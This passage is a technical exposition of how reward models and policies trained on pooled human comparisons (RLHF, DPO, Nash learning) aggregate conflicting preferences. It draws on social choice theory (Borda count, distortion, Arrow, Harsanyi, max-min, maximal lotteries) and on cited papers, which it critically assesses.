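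Whether it is bad to ignore how strongly people feel depends on who those people are. In the college example, it hurts students who need the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a method that catered to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

The policy then exaggerates the reward model's preference. At $s=20$ the best-fitting rewards are 1.50 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C. If the starting chatbot gives each response a third of the time and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy writes A 93% of the time and B 7%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, for two conflicting responses, training with a KL penalty raises the crowd's shares to the power $1/\beta$. With an 80:20 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one, so the policy almost never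 writes the response that a fifth of the crowd wanted.

### Which responses annotators compare

Developers rarely show annotators every pair equally often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to other ways of sampling pairs and to DPO. The reward, or the implicit reward in a DPO policy, then ranks responses by how likely each is to be preferred over another response drawn from the dataset. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on how often a third appears.

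In one example, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and both groups give a third response a middling value. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited comparisons.

Pooling can also favour a response that nobody values highly. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of people who read summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse preference, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, but medium summaries, which average 1, get the highest reward. They win just 50.3% of their comparisons, so a policy would settle on them only if the KL penalty were very weak.

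To see how often sampling matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups valued each answer. For 306 questions (20%), they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons, and for 136 they could change the winner. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Pew's respondents did not compare answers. They described themselves, for example by saying how likely they were to buy an electric car, and the researchers inferred utilities from the share of people who gave each answer. The 20% figure therefore suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but it is a poor estimate of how often the problem would affect a chatbot.

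### Pooled reward models in experiments

When Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on their artificial data with the hidden coin flip, the fitted reward closely followed the Borda count. Option 0.9, which is worth either 1.8 or nothing, has a higher average utility than option 0.79 but wins only 50% of its comparisons, while option 0.79 wins 89%.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters. Twenty preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons, then grouped the data into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each. They tested both approaches on raters held out from training.

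| Accuracy on held-out raters | One reward | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group labelled "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Separating the rewards helped, and the 21-point gain is too large to be chance. All three groups had 20 members, so the simulation can't support Gopinadh and colleagues' conclusion that averaging lets the majority dominate. Something other than size must explain why one group did better. The single reward's overall accuracy was also below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model learned badly in addition to averaging the groups' preferences.

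The evidence for the smaller gap is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. A quarter of the raters made about 240 test comparisons, or about 80 per group, so each group's accuracy is uncertain by five or six points. The group that the single reward served best was the worst served of the three after the split. Gopinadh and colleagues call the setting "noise-free", but the raters followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time. The reward models were logistic regressions on fixed text embeddings, and nobody trained a policy on them. The experiment illustrates how opposite preferences cancel out in a simple shared model, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a reward model that is itself a language model.

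### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can therefore do the same.

The poorer students could do this at $s=20$. Their favourite, C, has no chance, and honest answers lead to A, which is worth nothing to them. If they always pick B over C, B's average win rate rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A stays at 0.69, so B wins and the poorer students get a utility of 0.45 instead of 0. In this case, lying also raises the crowd's average utility.

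Misreporting preferences can also lower total welfare. At $s=1$, honest answers lead to B. The richer students prefer A only slightly, so when they answer honestly they pick it only slightly more often than B. If they always pick A over B, A's win rate rises to 0.70 and B's falls to 0.32, so the result switches to A. Each richer student then gains 0.05, while each poorer student loses 0.45.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for strategyproof ways to combine preferences, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their own. One method lets people vote on each choice the model will face and counts only the direction of each vote, so exaggerating has no effect. Another follows the preferences of one person picked at random. Their proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum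 of fixed features and that the developer has already collected everyone's preferences separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose work they discuss, deal with annotators who manipulate the comparisons themselves, and propose an approximately strategyproof learning algorithm.

Counting only which option each person prefers discards how strongly they prefer it, which a developer needs to know to find the option with the highest average utility. But a method that uses the strength of people's preferences gives them a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

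The theorem shows that annotators have a motive, but not whether they act on it. Contractors who will never use the chatbot have little to gain. The college chatbot's customers have more to gain, though one customer among thousands can barely change a win rate. The realistic worry is an organised group, or a few people who supply much of the data. In HH-RLHF, for example, annotators made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average.

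### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. It divides the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method trains. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible crowds. A method with a distortion of 1 loses nothing, and one with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable average utility. The analysis assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone has the same choice sharpness $s$, and the data is unlimited.

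If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 at $s=1$ and 10 at $s=20$. For sharp choosers it is close to $s/2$.

The proof constructs a group whose best response can't be identified from pairwise comparisons. The example uses $s=20$ and a long list of responses, one of them special. About 1% of people value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0, so they always pick the special one. The other 99% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.001. Because this difference is so small, they pick an ordinary response over the special one only 50.5% of the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50:50.

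No method can find the special response in this data except by luck, although its average utility is ten times that of any other. Someone in the minority has 1,000 times as much at stake as someone in the majority, but can shift the win rate only 100 times as far, from 50% to 100% instead of from 50% to 50.5%. The distortion is the ratio of 1,000 to 100, which is ten.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the bound holds even when each person makes several comparisons, so that a method could in principle detect that the same few people always choose the same response. The proof covers any method, including RLHF, that gives a response little probability when it loses to every other response by majority.

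RLHF's distortion can also exceed the lower bound. Without a KL penalty, it is at least about $s$ for large $s$, which is twice the unavoidable amount, and at most the square of the expression above. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in pairwise comparisons, achieves the lowest possible distortion.

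Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. Then $s \approx 4.6$ and the unavoidable distortion is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Squaring 2.34 gives an upper limit of about 5.5 on RLHF's distortion.

### When the penalty and the data don't match

These limits for RLHF no longer hold once a KL constraint keeps the policy near the starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can then grow exponentially with $s$.

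A version of their construction with $s=10$ shows how. The starting model writes responses X and Y about equally often and almost never writes Z, and the constraint lets training move probability between X and Y but not to Z. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. One person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. But annotators see Z about 22,000 times as often as X or Y, so the reward model learns about X and Y almost entirely from comparisons with Z.

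X and Y both lose nearly all of their comparisons with Z. The majority picks X over Z about 12 times in 100,000 and Y over Z about 5 times, a difference of only about 7. The tiny minority is enough to reverse this order, so that overall Y beats Z 25 times in 100,000 and X beats Z 22 times. Y therefore gets the higher reward and the policy moves towards it, although X is worth 500 times as much on average.

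RLHF's distortion also depends on how the pairs shown to annotators are chosen. The discussion so far has assumed that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues proved that if the choice of one response depends on the other, the distortion has no upper limit at any sharpness. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Deliberately varied sets of responses, such as those in Community Alignment, are not independent draws either. They are still worth using, but the guarantees for independent pairs don't cover them.

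The 22,000-to-1 imbalance suggests that the example is unusual. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model writes. They studied RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows with $s$ times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. With no mismatch, distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer can get close to this by having the starting model write the responses annotators compare. Reusing an old dataset written by other models doesn't guarantee this.

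### What a worst case leaves out

Distortion measures the worst case, and real groups of people may be nothing like it. At $s=20$ the bound is 10, but in the college example the ratio is only 1.08, because the pooled reward chooses A, with average utility 0.64, over B, with 0.69. The bound is infinite when everyone always picks their favourite. Yet Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used real ratings of four coffees and found that under a single policy trained for everyone by Nash learning, even the worst-served group lost only about a fifth of its achievable utility.

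The ratio can also be low when some people lose a lot. In the college example it is only 1.08, but a poorer student who gets A instead of B sees their utility fall from 0.45 to zero. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.

### Why average reward is a natural target

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who knows each group's reward but must train a single policy should maximise the average reward, weighted by group size. They reason that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 1 to all the poorer students' utilities shouldn't change which policy is best.

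Many ways of combining rewards fail this test. The max-min rule, for example, chooses the response whose worst-off group does best. With the original utilities it picks C, where the worst-off group gets 0.50. Adding 1 to all the poorer students' utilities makes the richer students the worst-off group for every response, so the rule picks A, even though the students' choices would be the same in both cases. The average picks B both times, because the addition raises each response's average by 0.2.

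Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass. A plain average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally, and they think any other weights would need a strong justification.

This is a good argument against applying max-min to rewards learned only from comparisons. It is weaker if the developer has other evidence about how well off people are, such as ratings with a fixed meaning for "useless". Averaging also needs an assumption, because choices can't separate how sharply someone chooses from how large their utilities are, so someone who chooses twice as sharply gets twice the influence. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone follows the same choice curve. They also acknowledge that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

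### What data the average requires

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward. One proof by Shirali and colleagues replaces a crowd with one in which a tenth of the people have the same preferences, ten times as strong, and the rest are indifferent. The average reward of every response is unchanged, but most of the choices are now random. As the share of people with preferences shrinks to a hundredth and then a thousandth, and their preferences strengthen in proportion, the data approaches a 50:50 split on every pair, regardless of which response has the higher average reward.

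A little information about annotators already helps. Shirali and colleagues derived a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons made by the same person. DPO treats the crowd as if everyone had the average reward gap, and the correction adds a term for how much the gap varies between people:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(\bar{d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar{d})\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

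Here $d$ is a person's reward gap between the two responses, $\bar{d}$ is its average and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Suppose half the people have a gap of 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, and the logistic function at that average gives $y_1$ a win rate of 73.1%. The true rate is 69.0%, and the corrected formula gives 68.6%.

The variance can be estimated from the paired comparisons. In this crowd, a randomly chosen person would pick $y_1$ twice in a row 51.3% of the time. If everyone were alike, the figure would be 0.690 squared, or 47.7%. Dividing the excess of 3.6 percentage points by the square of the curve's slope gives an estimated variance of 0.94, against a true value of 1. In practice, a model trained on many paired choices predicts these joint probabilities, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. In a small artificial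 test with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses near the middle, while the corrected version favoured the same responses as the average reward.

The correction is still an approximation. To reach the exact target, Shirali and colleagues assume that someone from every group judges every pair, and they train only on the pairs where all the groups agree. This works because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds among unanimous pairs equal the sum of the groups' reward gaps, which is $n$ times the average gap for $n$ groups. In the crowd above, both halves pick $y_1$ with probability $0.881 \times 0.5 = 0.440$ and both pick $y_2$ with probability $0.119 \times 0.5 = 0.060$. The odds are 7.4 to 1, or $e^2$, and the two groups' reward gaps sum to 2. A DPO loss that multiplies the policy's reward gap by $n$ is therefore consistent, meaning that training with it yields the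 right policy given enough data.

Keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree discards half of the data in this example. With ten groups that are nearly indifferent, only about 1 pair in 500 would remain.

Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three groups, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly on the groups' choices must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. The average reward gap between two responses depends only on the ratio of the chance of a unanimous "yes" to the chance of a unanimous "no". Split votes can become more or less common while that ratio stays the same, so a loss that used them would pull the policy away from the right answer for some populations. A consistent direct loss therefore cannot make good use of the data.

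They also tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. They then measured how often each trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average reward.

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random group's choice per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
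| Unanimous choices | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The gain of 4.3 points in each column makes the method look better than it is. For every pair, the researchers redrew the simulated choices until all three groups agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. Real annotators would not keep answering until they agreed.

For real data, Shirali and colleagues suggest giving up direct training. The developer instead fits a separate reward model for each group, averages the models' scores, relabels the comparisons with the average and then runs ordinary DPO. This method uses every comparison, including those on which people disagree, but the developer must first know which group each annotator belongs to, and then train and store a reward model for each group.

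## Choosing a rule for combining preferences

Averaging the groups' rewards, as Shirali and colleagues suggest, is one way to combine preferences. In the college example, response B wins under average utility, A wins under the Borda count if students always choose the response they value more, and C wins under the max-min rule. More comparisons wouldn't settle which rule is right, because the rules differ in how they weigh a small loss for many students against a large loss for a few. That is a moral question, but the answer has technical consequences because each rule needs different information and fails in different ways.

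| Rule | Response | Richer students' utility | Poorer students' utility | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | B | 0.75 | 0.45 | Utility differences, comparable between people |
| Borda count | A | 0.80 | 0 | Win rates |
| Max-min | C | 0.50 | 1.00 | Utility levels, comparable between groups |
| Nash product | B | 0.75 | 0.45 | Each person's utilities, with a meaningful zero |
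| Maximal lottery | A | 0.80 | 0 | Win rates |
| Random dictatorship | A 80%, C 20% | 0.74 | 0.20 | Each person's favourite |

The rows for the Borda count and the maximal lottery assume decisive choices.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The best-known argument for average utility rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the usual technical argument for combining preferences in AI. It has three main assumptions. Every person judges risky prospects by their expected utility. The AI system that acts for them does the same. And whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, or everyone is indifferent, the system agrees. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

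$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

To see why, suppose the chatbot flips a coin between A and C, which gives richer students an expected utility of 0.65 and poorer students 0.50. A system that maximises expected utility must value the coin flip at the average of its values for A and C. Now imagine a fourth response that gives the two groups 0.65 and 0.50 for certain. Everyone is indifferent between this response and the coin flip, so the system must be too, and must give the response the same average value. The same reasoning works for any two responses and any odds, and only a weighted sum fits all these cases.

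The max-min rule doesn't fit, because it assigns 0 to A and 0.50 to C but 0.50 to the coin flip, rather than their average, 0.25. The coin flip gets the higher value because it gives each group a chance. Someone who thinks that giving each group a chance is an improvement can accept Harsanyi's mathematics but reject his assumption that society should treat risk as an individual does.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that it can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful in itself. Harsanyi defended equal weights with a thought experiment in which you choose the chatbot's response before you know which student you will be, with the same chance of being each one. Your expected utility from each response would then equal its average utility across all students,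 so you would choose B. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would protect themselves against the worst position, which favours C. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) attributes the disagreement to different ideas of equity, since Harsanyi's rule treats people equally before they know their position, while Rawls's protects them from extreme deprivation afterwards.

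Harsanyi also assumed that people agree about probabilities, and his theorem fails if they don't, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. Two students may both want an affordable degree but disagree about an AI's response on grants because only one of them expects to get a grant. Adding up their preferences then mixes what they want with what they believe.

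### Comparing utility between people

A sum of utilities means little unless a point of utility is worth the same to different people. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he worried that even if we could measure how strongly each person feels, nobody could say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

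The result in the college example depends heavily on this exchange rate. A has the highest total if a point for a poorer student counts for less than 0.44 of a point for a richer one, B if it counts for between 0.44 and 1.82, and C if it counts for more than 1.82.

Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 also sets how much one person's utility counts relative to another's, so it isn't neutral. The richer students' utilities range only from 0.50 to 0.80, so rescaling more than triples the differences between them. The averages become 0.80 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.20 for C, and the choice changes from B to A. A developer who standardises each group's reward model before averaging may make this kind of change without noticing.

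Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He argues that people's utilities differ because of their circumstances and psychology, so a complete theory of psychology would let us predict how much anyone would value anything. We know only a little of that theory and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but those mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons, using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice.

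Harsanyi admits that some comparisons between people may be impossible, such as judging how much others really enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art. How much people value help with paying for college seems easier to compare. But chatbots also answer questions about religion and good taste, and preferences in those disputes may be no easier to compare than enjoyment of the art.

He also separates two kinds of comparison. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as how much each student gains when the chatbot moves from A to B. Max-min requires comparing levels, since someone has to identify the worst-off group. Developers who doubt that they can make either comparison can look for rules that need neither. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), for example, adapts voting rules so that rescaling one person's rewards doesn't affect the result.

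### Arrow's theorem and learned rewards

Voting rules avoid comparing utilities by using only rankings, but this has a price. Arrow asked for a procedure that turns people's rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too.
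- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair, for example, can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

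Fitting one reward to pooled comparisons can't produce a cycle, because the reward gives each response a number and numbers can always be ordered. But if people always choose the response they prefer, their comparisons reveal only their rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies and the fitted reward must violate one of its other conditions. When each response's score can be set separately, the reward ranks responses by Borda count and violates independence, the condition that the order of two responses should depend only on how people rank those two. That is why, in Shirali and colleagues' example, showing annotators a third response more often could reverse the order of the first two.

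The theorem does not apply to an average of comparable utilities. Whether A has a higher average than B depends only on how much students value A and B, and the average also meets the theorem's other conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using this kind of richer information is the most promising way to avoid Arrow's conclusion.

Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies to learned numerical rewards if each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero. Averaging separate Bradley-Terry rewards for the two groups of students therefore avoids the theorem only if the same difference in utility makes both groups equally likely to choose the option they prefer, as Shirali and colleagues assume.

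Hesitant choices are a middle case that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover, because win rates then carry some information about how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a separate impossibility result for this case.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that anyone combining rankings has to relax independence, which makes many reasonable rules available. These rules can disagree completely, as the paper's example with 23 voters shows (the letters are changed here).

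| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Each of the three options wins under a different rule. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, so Y wins.

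### What each rule protects

Average utility counts everyone's gains and losses, but it guarantees nobody a minimum. If poorer students made up less than 10% of the college chatbot's users, maximizing average utility would also mean choosing A, which leaves them with nothing.

**Borda count.** The Borda count rewards broad support. If 51% of people rank three options XYZ and 49% rank them YZX, a majority prefers X to each alternative, but Borda picks Y, which nobody ranks last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as favouring compromise over polarising responses, and reports the standard criticism that Borda favours bland ones. Neither description fits the college chatbot, where Borda with decisive choices picks A even though a fifth of the students rank it last. Borda does tend towards compromise, but too weakly to protect a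 minority of that size.

The count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which are common when a language model writes several versions of the same answer. Suppose the 23 voters get a fourth option, a copy of X that everyone ranks just below the original. The copy gets 20 points, but X rises from last place to first, with 43 points to Z's 40, because every voter now ranks X above at least one other option. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, correct this by giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. The developer then has to define when two responses are close.

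The **max-min** rule gives priority to whoever is worst off, so a large majority can't outvote a small group. But it ignores how much everyone else loses. Moving from B to C raises the lowest utility by only 0.05, from 0.45 to 0.50, but lowers every richer student's utility by 0.25. The choice also changes if the policy can randomise. Writing B 62.5% of the time and C 37.5% gives both groups an expected utility of 0.66, well above the 0.50 that C guarantees. The rule also protects only the groups that the developer has defined.

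**Nash product.** Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours more equal outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but for two people the products are 4 and 3. In the college crowd, the geometric mean of the students' utilities, which adjusts the product for the number of students, is $0.75^{0.8} \times 0.45^{0.2} = 0.68$ for B, 0.57 for C and zero for A.

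Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the choice stays the same and different people's utilities don't need a common unit. They do need a meaningful zero, because if all the poorer students' utilities were 2 points higher, the product would favour A, even though their comparisons between options would be the same. The choice also depends on whether the developer multiplies across people or groups. Multiplying one utility per group gives 0.34 for B and 0.50 for C, so C wins.

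The data must also record which person made each comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response a rule that favours equality should choose, though two are enough under some assumptions.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses, chosen without giving the responses scores. If we draw one response from it and one from any other distribution, a randomly chosen person will prefer the maximal lottery's response at least half the time on average.

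If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so the college chatbot always writes A. The 23 voters have no such winner because they prefer X to Y by one vote, Y to Z by three and Z to X by seven. In a three-way cycle like this, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks X 27% of the time, Y 64% and Z 9%.

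Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. (It shares only John Nash's name with the Nash product.) The developer trains a model to predict what share of people prefer one response to another, then treats that share as the payoff in a game between two policies. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case result:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

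Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice the policy learns by playing against versions of itself, which lets it mix responses when preferences form a cycle. A KL penalty on both players keeps them close to the starting model. Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion, but in the college example it does worse than a plain average.

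Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that neither Nash learning nor RLHF reflects how many people hold each view. If 50.1% of people prefer one response and 49.9% prefer the other, both methods always produce the first when there is no KL penalty. A tiny change in those percentages can therefore reverse the policy.

Maximal lotteries can also make an option less likely to be chosen when it gains support. Suppose one of the 23 voters who ranked the options ZYX moves X above Y. X's lead over Y grows from one vote to three, which raises Z's probability and lowers X's from 27% to 23%.

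### Representing groups in proportion to their size

Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should be at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. They also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that only a group containing everyone could make the policy write that group's favourite every time. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their first choice, fully meets both requirements. Under this rule, the college chatbot writes A 80% of the time and C 20%.

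Pairwise comparisons don't give enough information to carry this out. In the college crowd, 80% rank the responses ABC and 20% CBA. Suppose a second crowd has 60% ranking them ABC, 20% BAC and 20% CAB. If everyone always picks the response they rank higher, both crowds give the same results, with A beating B, A beating C and B beating C 80% of the time each. Yet 20% of the second crowd rank B first, and nobody in the first crowd does. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares fit the comparisons and build a policy close to that range. They can also adjust the method to favour a response that beats each of the others by majority.

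Proportional representation can leave everyone worse off. Random dictatorship gives richer students an expected utility of 0.74 and poorer students 0.20, but both groups would do better if the chatbot always wrote B. Kim and colleagues' measure of proportionality counts only first choices, so it gives no credit to a compromise that everyone ranks second. A poorer student who asks only once has a one-in-five chance of getting response C. The case for proportional rules seems stronger when people read many responses, as with a tool that suggests story ideas, than when they need one piece of advice.

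### Requirements that a fitted reward can break

The link between Bradley-Terry fitting and the Borda count assumes that a reward model can give any response any score. Real reward models must score responses that nobody has compared, so they use shared parameters, and changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. As a result, the model can violate even unanimous preferences, which the Borda count always respects.

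Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied this problem in a simple case. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This resembles freezing a language model and training only a final layer to output the reward. Ge and colleagues checked two requirements, or axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
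- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some choice of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward produces that ranking.

They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting can break both, even when every annotator compares every pair. The table uses their construction with illustrative numbers and an 80:20 split.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Majority's rank | Minority's rank | Fitted reward |
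|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.94 |
| P2 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.85 |
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.01 |
| Q2 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.92 |
| R1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.09 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone prefers R1 to R2, but R2 gets the higher reward. Most pairs compare a P, Q or R response with one from another family, and the first feature explains those results well. The fit therefore gives the first feature a weight of 0.93 and the second only 0.08. Ranking R1 above R2 would require the second weight to be more than twice the first, which would fit the other pairs worse. R1 and R2 are also so similar that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss. The fit also breaks the majority requirement, because weights of 1 and 4 would reproduce the majority's ranking.

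Switching to another common convex loss doesn't solve the problem. Fitting only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule using only those choices can guarantee Pareto optimality.

They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. The rule first excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could rank first, and fills the remaining places in the same way. A computer can check each step quickly with linear programming. The rule satisfies both axioms, and if a majority ranks a response first, the rule does too. In the college example that response is A, so satisfying these axioms does not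 help the poorer students.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The proofs show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, and complete unanimity is rare in large groups. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights. The problem remains in principle, since later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, cited by Halpern and colleagues, extends the unanimity failure to more flexible reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that, on synthetic and real preference data, broke both requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry fitting.

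### Whether to combine preferences at all

All these rules assume that each person has a ranking or a utility function to combine. Value pluralists hold that people care about several basic things, such as honesty, loyalty and comfort, that don't reduce to one. If these values are also incommensurable, even one person has no common scale for trading them off.

Suppose a student can't choose between a college near her sick mother and a better one far away. If she thought they were equally good, an extra $100 in aid from one college should make her choose it. If she still can't choose, she thinks neither is better but doesn't think they are equally good. A single reward can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Bradley-Terry fitting would treat her hesitation as a near-tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using ranges or several separate values instead of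 one number.

They also argue that annotators' answers often aren't the kind of preference that Harsanyi's theorem adds up, which is most naturally about what is good for each person. In their example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting every user equally might be a good way to measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote on harmfulness will miss it. The people it targets may be better informed, so even someone who only wants accurate labels has a reason to give their judgments more weight.

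Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to follow norms that the people affected have negotiated for each role. For example, a college adviser might have a duty to mention any aid a student could qualify for, even if many students find it boring. They point out that RLHF already uses something like these norms when annotators judge whether a response is harmless. They think that people can agree on such norms more easily than on how to compare everyone's utilities. They also doubt that any company would build a system that served all of humanity impartially, and fear that trying to build one would concentrate power in its creators.

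People may not agree on norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer three responses. A system can follow norms that people would hypothetically accept. Where a system's use barely affects others, people who disagree can use separate systems. Where it could seriously harm others, the researchers hope the parties can at least agree on minimum safety standards. The first response is the weakest because someone has to decide what people would accept, which gives the developer much of the discretion that negotiation was supposed to remove.

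Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers need social choice theory to make such decisions. Even a company that trains its model on written principles has to decide who helps write them and how to settle disagreements. Conitzer and colleagues expect explicit rules to make the result fairer, catch mistakes that a narrower group would miss and win broader acceptance. They suggest asking a jury to rank the responses to each prompt, then combining the rankings with a chosen rule before fitting the reward. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict each annotator's ratings, use it to simulate a representative population and combine the predictions.

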